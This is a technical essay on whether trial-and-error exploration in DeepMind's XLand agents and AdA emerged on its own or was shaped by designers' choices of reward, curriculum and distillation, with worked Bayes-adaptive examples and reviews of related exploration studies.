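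Suppose an arena has five objects, and exactly one of the 10 possible pairs makes the goal object. An agent that picks a pair at random each time, even if that pair has already failed, needs 10 tries on average and more than 10 in 35% of episodes. An agent that never repeats a failed pair needs 5.5 tries on average and at most 10. Ten episodes would usually be enough to tell the two agents apart, if wrong pairs do no harm and each episode has time for more than 10 tries.

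Nobody published such a count for AdA. The evidence for the phrase is rising scores, plus trajectories and videos that the team chose as representative. Scores are a poor substitute for a count because an agent that remembers its successes but forgets its failures also improves. With one test per trial in the five-object example, the chance of succeeding in the last trial would be as follows.

| Trials in the episode | Agent that may repeat failed pairs | Agent that never repeats them |
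|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% |
| 8 | 57% | 80% |
| 13 | 75% | 100% |

Up to three trials the two are nearly indistinguishable, and AdA made its largest gain between one trial and two.

The probe task "3 spheres jumbled" could show more clearly whether AdA learns from failure. Holding the right one of three spheres creates the goal object, and the time limit lets the player reach only one sphere per trial. An agent that rules out the spheres that failed should always succeed by the third trial, while one that remembers only successes would do so 70% of the time. Bauer and colleagues don't compare AdA's success rate with these two figures.

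Even an average of 5.5 tries would not show that the agent tests hypotheses, since a program that works through a fixed list of pairs also averages 5.5. In a stricter test, the visible part of the rule would name one of the two objects, leaving only four possible pairs. An agent that used this clue would need 2.5 tries on average, while one that ignored it would still need 5.5. A simple count of tries could support calling AdA's behavior systematic, but calling it hypothesis-driven requires evidence that AdA uses what it knows to choose between tests.

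A random baseline would also help, but Bauer and colleagues report none for AdA. They mention that in Alchemy, the earlier benchmark that inspired the production rules, a comparable agent did only marginally better than a random heuristic.

### Measuring exploration directly

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent agent with a small memory network that keeps learning as the agent acts, while the agent's other weights stay fixed. One of the paper's direct measurements comes from a maze on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent earns a reward only by reaching a hidden goal, and it gets ten attempts of up to 500 steps at the same maze.

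Besides success, the team measured coverage, the share of the accessible maze that the agent visits, and the overlap between consecutive attempts. Overlap is 1 when two attempts visit exactly the same places and 0 when they share none. METTA covered 45% of the maze with an overlap of 0.79 and averaged 195 steps per attempt. Two agents with attention-based memories did worse. ECET covered 25% with an overlap of 0.94 and averaged 427 steps, and TrMRL covered 33% with an overlap of 1.00 and averaged 373 steps.

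METTA's evaluation procedure removes the randomness from the agent's actions, so an agent that made no use of its earlier attempts would be expected to show an overlap of 1.00. When Najar and colleagues switched off the learning in METTA's memory network, its success on unfamiliar mazes fell sharply. The same change made little difference on a set of robot-arm tasks in which the agent can see the goal and does not have to find it.

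These measures are more informative than representative trajectories, but overlap across all ten attempts includes some desirable repetition, because an agent that has found the goal should take the same route again. An overlap of 0.79 is still high, since two attempts that visit equally many places would have about 88% of them in common. Overlap before the first success would measure exploration better. The equivalent for AdA would be the share of its tests before its first success that repeat a pair it has already seen fail.

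## What the designers rewarded and what they did not

Stooke and colleagues call trial-and-error experimentation, simple tool use and option switching "emergent heuristic behaviours" in their paper's abstract. This is true in a narrow sense, because no term in the final reward refers to any of them. But the designers also used a different reward early on, copied some agents and discarded others, filtered the training tasks and added special parts to the network. The early reward, which the agent earned for changing things, comes close to rewarding experimentation directly.

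### A reward for changing things

Stooke and colleagues argue that ordinary XLand reward, one point for every step on which the goal is met, discourages an agent early in training from touching anything. The agent can't see its reward, so it may have met its goal without knowing it, and moving any object might then lose it points.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance the goal is already met, and that moving an object at random spoils a met goal 90% of the time and completes an unmet one 2% of the time. A random move then has a 27% chance of losing the reward and a 1.4% chance of gaining it, so an agent that learns from such moves will learn to leave objects alone.

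Self reward-play replaces the ordinary reward with

r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|,

where rₜ is the ordinary reward at step t. The agent earns a point whenever its goal changes from unmet to met or from met to unmet. With the numbers above, a random move now has a 28.4% chance of earning a point, and standing still earns nothing.

If an agent's ordinary rewards over five steps are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, its ordinary total is 3. Its self reward-play total is 2, one point for entering the rewarded state and one for leaving it. If the agent had also met its goal on the fifth step, its ordinary total would have been 4 and its self reward-play total 1.

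Stooke and colleagues compare this to a game the agent plays against itself. Two players take turns in the same world without a reset, one trying to satisfy the goal and the other its negation.

Self reward-play also modifies the discount, the factor by which the learning algorithm shrinks later rewards. The discount is normally 0.99 per step, so a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37. Under self reward-play it drops to zero at every change, so rewards after the change don't count, and the value of a situation depends only on how soon the next change will come. An agent that knocks a sphere off a high ledge gets full credit for the change even if it will need a minute to fetch the sphere back. Training then rewards it for reversing the change as fast as it can.

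Moving an object earns nothing unless it changes the state of the goal, so the agents were not quite rewarded for disturbing objects. But an agent that cannot plan yet has few better ways to change that state than to move many things about. The reward is less closely linked to the slab that the agent threw in the climbing game. Slabs never appear in goals, so throwing one would seldom have earned a point, and a habit of throwing slabs would have had to spread from objects that do appear in goals.

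Self reward-play also does not reward the agent for keeping its goal satisfied. It would have rewarded the agent for pulling the cubes apart again, so it did not teach the agent to leave them in the right arrangement at the end of the cube game.

### Five generations of agents

Stooke and colleagues trained five successive generations of agents and used self reward-play only in the first two. Each generation was a population of agents that trained in parallel. In a procedure called population-based training, the system periodically compared the agents and replaced a worse agent's network weights and training settings with those of a better one, making small random changes to the settings. The effect of this procedure depends on how the system judges which agent is better.

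In the first two generations, the designers judged agents by participation, the percentage of tasks on which an agent earns any reward. They also used participation to pick the best agent from each of these generations. They therefore selected for exploration twice, through the reward and through the copying.

From the third generation on, the agents trained on ordinary reward. They were now compared by normalised scores, which divide an agent's reward on a task by an estimate of what the best known agents earn on it, so a score can exceed 100%. An agent replaced another only if it did at least as well at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of these scores.

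| On the held-out test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| 10th-percentile score | 23% | 82% |
| 50th-percentile score | 79% | 112% |

The paper shows generations 1, 3 and 4 only as curves. No agent scored on the last few per cent of tasks, all of which Stooke and colleagues found to be impossible, such as making an unwilling co-player hold an object. So by the end of the second generation, participation was within about four points of its ceiling. Agents trained to cause changes had learned to reach a rewarded state on almost every task, but they were slow to reach it or did not stay in it, and later generations improved mainly on that.

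Every new generation began with fresh networks. The best agent of each earlier generation stayed on as a co-player, both in training and in the games by which the system compared agents, so it could shape its successors by playing with or against them. A more direct way for its habits to pass on was distillation. For its first four billion steps, each agent from the second generation on had an extra training term that pulled its action probabilities towards those of the previous generation's best agent. The term was

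(1 − rₜ₋₁) × KL(teacher ‖ student),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first factor is 0 whenever the agent's goal was met on the previous step, so the student imitates only while it is earning nothing. Stooke and colleagues explain that they didn't want to replicate the teacher but to "provide assistance with exploration".

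The third generation's teacher had trained on self reward-play. The students copied the teacher's behavior only while its goal was unmet, including any habit of disturbing its surroundings, so they did not copy its habit of undoing a goal it had just met. The fourth and fifth generations each imitated the best agent of the generation before. Self reward-play could influence the final agent through this chain, and less directly through the early agents that stayed on as co-players.

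A copied habit might have faded during later training. The 13 saved versions of the fifth-generation agent are ten billion steps apart, so its training lasted at least 120 billion steps, of which the imitation phase was about 3%. That left plenty of time for ordinary reward to remove a habit that made the agent lose points. An agent that undoes a met goal loses points in every game it would otherwise win. Throwing objects about while stuck usually makes no difference to the score, because an agent that doesn't know how to proceed earns zero either way. Ordinary reward therefore does little to remove that habit, which could plausibly have lasted through three generations.

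### Which tasks the agents practised on

The designers also shaped the agent's habits through the tasks. Most randomly generated XLand tasks are too easy or too hard to teach a given agent anything. A procedure called dynamic task generation therefore tried out each candidate task with ten games by the agent and ten by a control policy that chose its actions at random. The agent trained on the task only if it passed three tests:

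1. The agent does not already do well. The chance that its reward exceeds a threshold must be low.
2. The agent does better than random. The chance that it beats the control by some margin must be high.
3. Random action does badly. The control's average reward must be below a threshold.

Stooke and colleagues give example settings. With a limit of 5 for the control, a task is rejected if random actions average 5 or more of the 900 possible points. With a limit of 450 for the agent and an allowed chance of 0.1, a task is rejected if the agent scores above 450 in even one game in ten. Each agent had its own thresholds, which population-based training adjusted along with the other settings.

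The limit on the control is meant to remove tasks that teach the agent nothing, but it probably also removes many tasks where the agent should leave the objects alone. Suppose the goal is met at the start and stays met until someone disturbs a particular cube. An agent that moves at random will usually collect more than five points before it bumps into the cube, so the example setting would exclude the task from training. The final agent may therefore have had little practice at leaving objects alone.

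The mix of tasks shifted in the same direction, as the number of relations the agent had to change before it could earn any reward gradually rose during training. This resulted from the filter and the agents' improving skill, not from a deliberate choice. Agents that tend to interfere do well on such tasks, and training can't distinguish an agent that interferes because the goal requires it from one that interferes anyway.

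By contrast, the later agents had fewer occasions to choose between options, because from the third generation on the filter favoured stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options. Still, an opponent who blocks one option gives a player a good reason to switch to another.

The designers had already applied a related filter to the arenas. They trained a separate agent on a single goal, being near one particular object, in worlds that a program kept altering. The program added a new world to the training set if the agent succeeded in at least one of 100 games but in fewer than half. The worlds grew more complex, with long routes, forks and hidden targets, and Stooke and colleagues drew on this collection when they generated tasks for the main agents. The designers therefore selected for skill at searching an arena for something out of sight, even though they never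 rewarded searching itself.

### What happened when the designers removed parts

To find out which of these choices mattered, Stooke and colleagues trained agents with parts of the method removed. In one set of runs, which covered early learning from scratch, agents trained with the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Participation dropped significantly when the team removed dynamic task generation, the zero discount and self reward-play in turn. With all three removed, the agent learned no meaningful policy.

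This is strong evidence that the 2021 agents did not start exploring by themselves on ordinary reward and a fixed mix of tasks, so the word "emergent" is misleading if it suggests that they did. Agents in much smaller worlds can learn to explore without such help. But the runs measured participation, which an agent can raise by navigating better or by moving more objects, and they don't show which of these self reward-play taught.

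A second set of runs imitated the conditions of the third generation and lasted 20 billion steps. The agents trained on ordinary reward after distillation from a teacher trained with self reward-play. Replacing population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings lowered the best agent's 10th-percentile score by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler network lowered it by about another 30%. Removing dynamic task generation "whilst keeping other aspects constant" lowered it by about 65%.

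It is unclear what the last figure is a percentage of. The three losses add up to 115%, so they can't all be shares of the full method's score. If each is a share of the score left after the previous loss, the first two leave 56% of the full method's score and the last leaves about 20%. If the last run changed only the task generation, it kept 35%. Either way, the choice of tasks made the biggest difference.

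The loss from removing the goal-attention module is relevant to option switching, but the score covers all kinds of goals, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 30% difference came from goals with several options. An agent without the module might still switch options, but less often or less well. Counting switches in both agents would settle this, but the ablation report doesn't include a count.

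Every agent in this second set of runs had a teacher trained with self reward-play. None of the comparisons removes that influence, which limits what the runs can show about experimentation.

### How AdA differs

The 2023 agent, AdA, comes closer to doing so. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* states that AdA's training used neither population-based training nor shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that steer learning towards the real goal. AdA had a teacher for its first four billion steps, but the teacher had learned from scratch on the same reward. Any habits the teacher passed on were therefore ones that this reward had produced or at least not removed.

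AdA still tries out combinations of objects, so an XLand agent can learn some form of experimentation without self reward-play. This does not settle where the 2021 agent's behaviour came from, because the two agents differ in many other ways. AdA receives its previous reward as an input, has a much larger memory and learns by a different algorithm. Its behaviour is also more specific. It brings two objects together to see what they make, whereas the 2021 agent shuffled cubes until they looked right.

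The agent's designers selected for experimenting through the tasks. They hid the rules, let the agent keep its memory across trials and gave it up to six trials, so an agent that tested objects and remembered the results would earn more reward than one that didn't. They also chose the network with this in mind. In their comparison, an agent with a plain recurrent network, which compresses its past into a fixed set of numbers, fell far behind agents that could look back at stored moments from earlier trials.

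Distillation seems to have served mainly to help large networks start learning. Bauer and colleagues found that, without a teacher, a network with 265 million parameters in its Transformer, the part that holds the memory, did much worse than one with 23 million. With the small network as its teacher, the large one clearly outperformed it. Even a student the same size as its teacher benefited a good deal, although the comparison counted the teacher's experience as part of the student's. They suspect that an agent forms poor internal representations early in training and that a student with a teacher avoids them.

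AdA's curriculum came in two versions. No-op filtering extends dynamic task generation and compares AdA with a control that takes no action, instead of one that acts at random. Prioritised level replay has no control policy and keeps a fixed-size archive of tasks, each scored by an estimate of the agent's regret, the gap between the reward it got and the best it could have got. Sometimes AdA trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise, the system tries out a new task and, if its estimated regret is higher than the lowest in the archive, replaces that lowest-scoring task with it.

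Only the last trial counts towards a task's score, because Bauer and colleagues wanted tasks that were still difficult after AdA had had a chance to adapt. This favours tasks on which better exploration, or better use of what the agent has found, would still help. It also keeps tasks that are hard for unrelated reasons, such as fiddly object handling.

Under both methods, training began with simple tasks and moved to more complex ones, including tasks with more production rules, which take more trial and error, although neither method measures the number of rules. Agents trained with either method did far better than an agent trained on randomly drawn tasks. Prioritised level replay, which was used to train the main AdA agents, did slightly better than the other method, especially with many trials.

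Prioritised level replay is better suited than the 2021 filter to correcting a harmful drive. If AdA had a harmful habit of touching things, tasks where touching is a mistake would leave a large gap between its reward and the best possible one, so they ought to stay in the archive until training removed the habit. The 2021 filter drops tasks on which a random or idle player scores well, so it gives no such correction. But prioritised level replay can't know the best possible reward, so it estimates the gap using substitutes such as the agent's errors in predicting future reward. An agent that always spoils a task and correctly expects to earn nothing makes small errors, so the task might drop out as if the agent had mastered it.

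### Chosen directly, indirectly or not at all

Another training choice bears on the 2021 agent's ability to recognise success, which Stooke and colleagues list in their conclusions as a general heuristic, alongside experimentation. During training, the network had to predict whether each relation in its current goal was true, and the simulator supplied the correct answers. The goal-attention module also takes this prediction as an input. The agent still had to combine the relations into a judgement about the whole goal and stop when it judged the goal met. But in the cube game, training had directly taught the network to tell whether two cubes were near each other.

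The table sorts the behaviours by how the designers favoured them.

| Behaviour | What favoured it | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing options (2021 agent) | The goal-attention module and the training terms that go with it | Directly |
| Telling whether the relations in the goal hold (2021 agent) | Training on the right answers from the simulator | Directly |
| Changing whether the goal is met (generations 1 and 2) | Self reward-play, and copying by participation | Directly |
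| Moving objects about when stuck (2021 agent) | Imitation of agents trained with self reward-play, and few tasks that call for restraint | Indirectly, if it is a habit |
| Testing combinations of objects (AdA) | Hidden rules, repeated trials and a curriculum based on the last trial | Indirectly |
| Freezing a slab and climbing it (2021 agent) | No known choice | No |

Climbing a slab is the best candidate for a behaviour that nobody selected, though it also has the weakest evidence. The generator never produced ledge tasks, so the curriculum could not pick them.

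A behaviour that designers chose indirectly can still be a conditional tactic. AdA's testing is a good example. It arose because testing earned reward, and an agent that tested only when it helped would have earned at least as much. The 2021 agent's habit of moving things when stuck is less clearly one, because the early reward applied whatever the goal was and later training put little pressure on the agent to limit the habit to situations where it helped.

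### The comparison that is missing

A researcher would need two lines of agents with the same five generations, tasks and networks to tell a trained-in habit from one that emerged. One line would use self reward-play in the first two generations, as the original did, and the other would use ordinary reward throughout.

The second line would start badly because removing self reward-play lowers participation. If its fifth generation then threw fewer objects about, that might only be because it was a weaker agent. The researcher should let its early generations train longer, until their participation matches that of the first line, and abandon the comparison if it never does. Stooke and colleagues report 50,000 steps a second for each agent, so a run of 16 billion steps takes just under four days. A laboratory of DeepMind's size could easily run a first-generation check.

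The measure should be how many objects the final agent moves per minute in games where moving them can't help, such as one with the target on a ledge too high for any ramp. If the line with self reward-play moves many more, the early reward is the source of the habit, probably through distillation. If both lines move about the same number, the remaining explanation is the mix of tasks. A third line could test that by adding tasks in which the goal is met at the start and any disturbance spoils it.

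Even without new training runs, anyone with the saved agents could look for evidence of where the habit came from by counting useless moves in each generation. If it came from self reward-play, the count should be high at the end of the second generation and still high in the third after its four billion steps of imitation. If the third-generation agents lost the habit and later generations developed it again on ordinary reward, there would be a stronger case for calling it emergent.

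## When reward alone teaches an agent to explore

AdA learned to test objects from ordinary reward, without self reward-play, and decision theory can explain how. An agent that faces many tasks, and can't tell at the start which one it has been given, often earns more reward by finding out. Decision theory also predicts when finding out stops being worthwhile, which can help distinguish a conditional tactic from a standing drive.

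### What a test is worth

Suppose an arena holds two objects. The agent knows that one gives a reward of 0.5 in every trial. It has never tried the other, which gives a reward of 1 in every trial in 40% of such tasks and 0 in every trial in the rest. Trying the second object once shows the agent which kind of task it is in.

Over k trials, an agent that always uses the known object earns 0.5k. An agent that starts by testing the unknown object earns k in the 40% of tasks where the object is good. In the other 60% it earns nothing in the first trial and then returns to the known object for 0.5(k − 1). On average it earns

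0.4k + 0.6 × 0.5(k − 1) = 0.7k − 0.3.

With one trial, testing earns an average reward of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for using the known object. In each later trial, having tested adds 0.2 on average, because in 40% of tasks the agent has found something that gives 0.5 more reward. Over two trials, testing therefore earns 1.1 compared with 1.0, and its lead grows with each further trial.

Theorists call the general form of this calculation Bayes-adaptive. The agent holds beliefs, that is, a probability for each task it might be in, and updates them by Bayes' rule as results come in. Each action brings a reward and may also change the beliefs. The value of action a under beliefs b is

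Q(a, b) = Σᵣ p(r | a, b) [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(a′, b′) ],

where r is a possible reward, p(r | a, b) is its probability under the current beliefs, b′ stands for the beliefs after the agent has seen r, and γ is the discount on later reward. The formula has no term for curiosity or knowledge. Information counts only through b′, and only if b′ leads the agent to a better next action. If the known object paid 1, a test of the other could never improve the agent's choice, and it would be worthless however many trials remained.

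In the two-object task, b is the probability that the untested object is good. Testing is better when b is greater than 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of trials left. That threshold is one half with one trial left, one third with two and one eleventh with ten. An agent whose belief stays at 40% should therefore test if two or more trials remain, but not if only one does. If it tests, it should do so immediately, because each trial of delay lowers its expected reward by 0.2.

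An agent using a conditional tactic would follow this rule, taking the known object in a single trial and leaving an object alone if a sign showed it was worthless. An agent with a standing drive to test objects would test in both cases. It would lose 0.1 on average in the single trial and 0.5 each time it handled an object it could have known was worthless. Training may do little to prevent this. If one training task in fifty has a single trial, needless testing there lowers the average score per task by only 0.002 points.

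The formula gives an option no extra value for being unknown. As *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out, a Bayes-optimal agent, which always picks the action with the highest value under the formula, is neutral about ambiguity. It treats a guessed 40% chance the same as a measured one, whereas people tend to avoid ambiguity. The paper also describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to ambiguity, so neutrality depends on how designers train an agent.

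### Where the agent gets its beliefs

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* how a trained agent can act as if it knew that the chance is 40%, even though nobody tells it. Training repeatedly draws a task, lets the agent act without telling it which task it is, and adjusts the weights according to the result. Suppose 1,000 training tasks look the same at the start and the untested object is good in 400 of them. An agent that tests the object will then earn, on average, what the formula gives for b = 0.4. Once the agent has some experience, the same reasoning applies to the tasks that fit what it has seen. The weights respond to averages over exactly the tasks that are still possible under Bayes' rule, so the network never has to apply the rule explicitly.

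Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in t tosses, the correct probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(t + 2), which is 3/4 after two heads in two tosses. They trained a small recurrent network on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses, and its memory ended up organized much like the grid of head and tail counts that an ideal predictor would keep.

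This explanation assumes that training finds the best possible function, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The network also needs enough memory for every distinction that matters. Choosing actions adds a difficulty because the best ones are unknown when training starts, so the agent has to improve how it acts while it learns what the results of its actions mean.

The kind of training also matters. Ortega and colleagues distinguish reward training, which pushes an agent towards Bayes-optimal choices, from training an agent to imitate experts who know which task they are in. Imitation leads to Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible task at random from its beliefs and acts as if that task were the real one. In the two-object task, a Thompson sampler tries the untested object with 40% probability, however many trials are left.

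### Checking trained agents against the ideal

In a few small tasks, researchers can compute the Bayes-optimal policy and compare a trained agent with it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. In a bandit, each pull of an arm gives a random reward from a distribution that the agent has to discover. Each bandit lasted 20 pulls. The agents were recurrent networks that learned from reward alone over 100 million steps.

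The team trained ten agents for each task, and these earned practically the same rewards as the optimal agent. The separate training runs differed early on but converged on similar behaviour.

The team also compared what the agents kept in memory. They trained a second network to translate one agent's memory states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states still produced the right outputs. Translation worked well from the trained agent to the optimal one but was less accurate in reverse, probably because the trained agent stores details it doesn't need, such as the order in which heads and tails came up. When the team gave agents only a short window of recent steps instead of a full memory, performance dropped sharply.

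This is strong evidence that reward can teach useful exploration in small tasks, but much weaker evidence about useless exploration. Several policies can be equally good in a bandit, so Mikulik and colleagues compared total rewards instead of individual choices. A pointless pull that didn't reduce the total would not show up in that comparison. They also drew the test tasks from the same distributions as the training tasks, and did not include a bandit in which exploring could not help, which would have tested for a drive.

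An agent can also make good decisions without holding Bayesian beliefs. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers trained to imitate examples labelled with the best action, which in theory should produce a Thompson sampler. In a bandit, a model with Bayesian beliefs should ignore the order of past results, because the order carries no information. Its expected future beliefs should also equal its present ones, because if it could predict which way it would change its mind, it should have changed it already. The transformers consistently failed the order test, even when their decisions closely tracked Thompson sampling. The second test requires a model to predict rewards as well, and the versions that did so failed it too. Such a model may do well on familiar tasks but stop exploring at a different point than the theory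 predicts.

A designer can also distort an agent's exploration by rewarding intermediate steps. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, built a task in which the agent must name a hidden target and may first consult tools that give noisy evidence. Every call reduces the reward for a correct answer, so a call is worth making only if it improves the answer enough. They prove that rewards for intermediate steps are safe only if every action that is best for those rewards is also best for the final outcome. In their experiments, models trained on different rewards learned different decision policies.

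A bonus of 0.2 for testing would break their condition in the two-object task. With one trial, testing would then give a reward of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for not testing, so training would reinforce testing that gives the agent no useful information. Self reward-play went further and replaced the reward for success altogether.

### When reward teaches an agent not to explore

Training on total reward can also produce too little exploration. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, trace this to early training, when an agent doesn't yet reliably use what it learns. Suppose that in the two-object task, a beginner that has tested picks the better object in later trials with probability q. Each later trial then earns 0.2 + 0.5q on average, against 0.5 for a beginner that always takes the known object. If the beginner chooses at random (q = 0.5), a later trial earns only 0.45,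 so testing lowers total reward however many trials there are. Testing raises total reward in the long run only if q exceeds 0.6, and with only two trials q has to exceed 0.8.

Reward therefore teaches the beginner to avoid testing. Once the agent stops testing, it has no discoveries to practise using, so q never rises. Longer training doesn't help, because the agent's own behaviour keeps reinforcing the habit.

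Norman and Clune demonstrated this in three kinds of task, using established methods that train one policy on the total reward from a series of attempts. In a bandit with 100 pulls, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the others average 0, although the best of them gives more than 0.5. Four of five runs of a method called RL² learned to pull only the guaranteed arm and earned 50 points. In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moves blindly around a grid where two thirds of the reward locations are harmful. It has to return to a good location more than three times to make up for the reward lost while searching. In Ray Maze, the agent can see three reward locations but can't tell which are good. Each has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1, so the first visit loses 0.4 on average.

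| Average total reward | Bandit | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not compared | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not compared | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In Ray Maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot. The established methods did much better when Norman and Clune changed the bandit and the treasure rooms so that exploring no longer meant giving up immediate reward. So these methods can learn to explore, but they fail when exploring lowers reward before the agent has learned to benefit from it.

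First-Explore avoids the trap with two policies. The exploit policy is trained to maximize reward in its next attempt. The explore policy is rewarded when the exploit attempt that follows it scores higher than the earlier ones, regardless of how much reward is lost while exploring. After training, a search finds the number of exploring attempts that gives the highest total reward.

The explore policy is a drive because it explores regardless of immediate losses, and its designers built it that way on purpose. Norman and Clune warn that a chef robot with such a policy might try recipes that endanger people. The search for the best number of exploring attempts limits the drive, but it chooses one number for a whole family of tasks, so the agent would still make those attempts on a task whose answer was visible.

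The trap could also explain why AdA never appeared to give up reward for information in its first trials. Norman and Clune raised this possibility but did not test it. If they are right, AdA has no drive to experiment and tests only when the test is also its best bet for immediate reward.

### Exploration without a bonus

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked what conditions an agent needs to explore when it receives no reward for exploring. They call its objective greedy, meaning that it includes no bonus for novelty or uncertainty. In the main runs, the objective still counts reward from later episodes, with a discount factor of 0.9 per episode. They proposed three conditions: the environment must repeat, the agent must remember, and training must credit an action with its later benefits.

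Their agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a language model from Meta, with a small set of extra trainable weights. It reads a record of recent actions, observations and rewards and estimates the value of each available action. They trained it with deep Q-learning, which adjusts these estimates towards the reward received plus the estimated value of what follows. All the training data came from uniformly random actions. Before each test, Rentschler and Roberts filled the agent's context with more random play.

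One environment was a bandit with three arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise 0. An episode is a single pull. The other was a version of Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes and a goal, where reaching the goal after t steps gives a reward of 1/t. After each episode, the program draws new arms or a new grid with probability 1/n. The episodes between draws form a block, which lasts n episodes on average. The scores below are scaled so that random play averages 0 and a player who knows the best actions averages 1. The epsilon-greedy rule usually picks the arm that has done best so far and occasionally picks a random one.

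| Average block length | Bandit, trained agent | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Bandit, epsilon-greedy | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The trained agent beat both standard rules at every length from 3 up. This is less surprising than it looks, because those rules are designed to do well over very long runs. When the bandit changed after every pull, the score fell to about zero.

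Memory had a similar effect when Rentschler and Roberts varied the number of tokens, the small units of text the model reads, and kept the average block at 30 episodes.

| Tokens of context | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | not reported |

The bandit agent needed only a short record, but the Frozen Lake agent lost most of its score with a 256-token context because each of its episodes takes up more of that context. The bandit agent's higher score at 256 tokens than at 1,024 may be chance, since the uncertainty ranges overlap.

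Rentschler and Roberts's results suggest that exploration is useless without recurring structure or memory, but they don't establish that it disappears, as the paper concludes. When every pull comes from a new bandit, no policy can beat random play. Thompson sampling also scored about zero there, although it keeps choosing by its uncertain beliefs. An agent that forgets its results would earn the same on average whether it kept testing arms or always pulled the same one. Exploration would stop in these settings if it were a conditional tactic and continue if it were a standing drive, but the score would be zero either way.

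Ten runs on one Frozen Lake grid give the most direct view of the agent's behaviour. In the first three episodes, the agent spent about 9% of its time on holes. From the eighth episode on, it spent about 0.2% there and a growing share on routes to the goal. In some runs, it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, as we would expect if exploration were a conditional tactic. In others, it never found the goal. Even in late episodes, the agent spent almost three quarters of its time on the starting square and the one below it, often walking into walls.

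### Exploring when later episodes count for nothing

To test their third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set the discount between episodes to zero. Training then credited each bandit pull only with its own reward. In the two-object task, this makes the untested object worth 0.4 and the known one 0.5, however many trials are left, so the agent should never try the untested one.

The bandit agent's performance hardly changed. The Frozen Lake agent fell from 0.67 to 0.41 but still far outperformed random play. Rentschler and Roberts had expected exploration to vanish, and they propose an explanation they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network trained this way should estimate the average reward of each arm, and an agent that always picks the highest average has no reason to explore. But a transformer's output can vary with irrelevant details of a long context. If the estimates vary more when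 there is less evidence, each one resembles a random draw from the plausible values, and picking the highest draw amounts to Thompson sampling.

Their evidence is that the agent, given the same bandit with different random histories in its context, made different choices at first and more consistent ones as results came in. They acknowledge that they haven't established the mechanism theoretically.

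A Thompson sampler does well in the two-object task without taking account of the future.

| Trials | Always the known object | Test first | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 2.95 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.70 | 6.40 |

With ten trials, the agent earns nearly as much reward as one that tests immediately. With one trial, it still tests 40% of the time, which lowers its average reward by 0.04.

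This kind of exploration is a by-product of uncertain estimates. The agent's pulls produce information that increases later reward, but training never reinforced a pull for that reason, so the exploration is not instrumental in the strict sense. Unlike a drive to handle objects, it would end once the agent knew how much reward the object gives. It would still continue in the last trial, where a conditional tactic stops. An observer who saw only long episodes could easily mistake it for planning.

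A simpler explanation for the bandit result is that the agent always picks the arm with the highest expected reward, without any Thompson sampling. If each arm's chance of giving a reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an untried arm has an expected reward of 1/2. This falls to 1/3 after one loss and rises to 2/3 after one win. The agent will therefore leave a losing arm for an untried one, which looks like exploring. At the start all three arms are tied, so small differences in the context decide which one it picks. Its choices would vary at first and settle later, as Rentschler and Roberts observed.

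Norman and Clune's bandit with a guaranteed arm could separate the two explanations. An agent that compares averages and ignores the future would always take the guaranteed 0.5, while a Thompson sampler would sometimes try another arm. Rentschler and Roberts didn't run this test. Their random training data also protected the agent from the trap Norman and Clune describe, because it included results for every arm, whatever the agent would have chosen. An agent that learns from its own actions, as AdA does, doesn't have this protection.

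### How a transformer uses what it has found

An experiment is useful only if the agent can use the result to act better while its weights stay fixed. Fang and Rajan (2025) studied how a small transformer does this in *From Memories to Maps*. They gave it a record of maze exploration it had not done itself and trained it to predict the best move from a given position. The mazes were either 5×5 grids or branching trees, and the test mazes contained observations the model had never seen.

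In many test grids, the model went straight to the goal after the reward had appeared once in its record. In more than 60% of the simulations designed to test for shortcuts, it found a shorter path than the one in the record, often through squares that did not appear there. Random moves would have done so 2% of the time. Standard Q-learning, trained on the same record, did worse.

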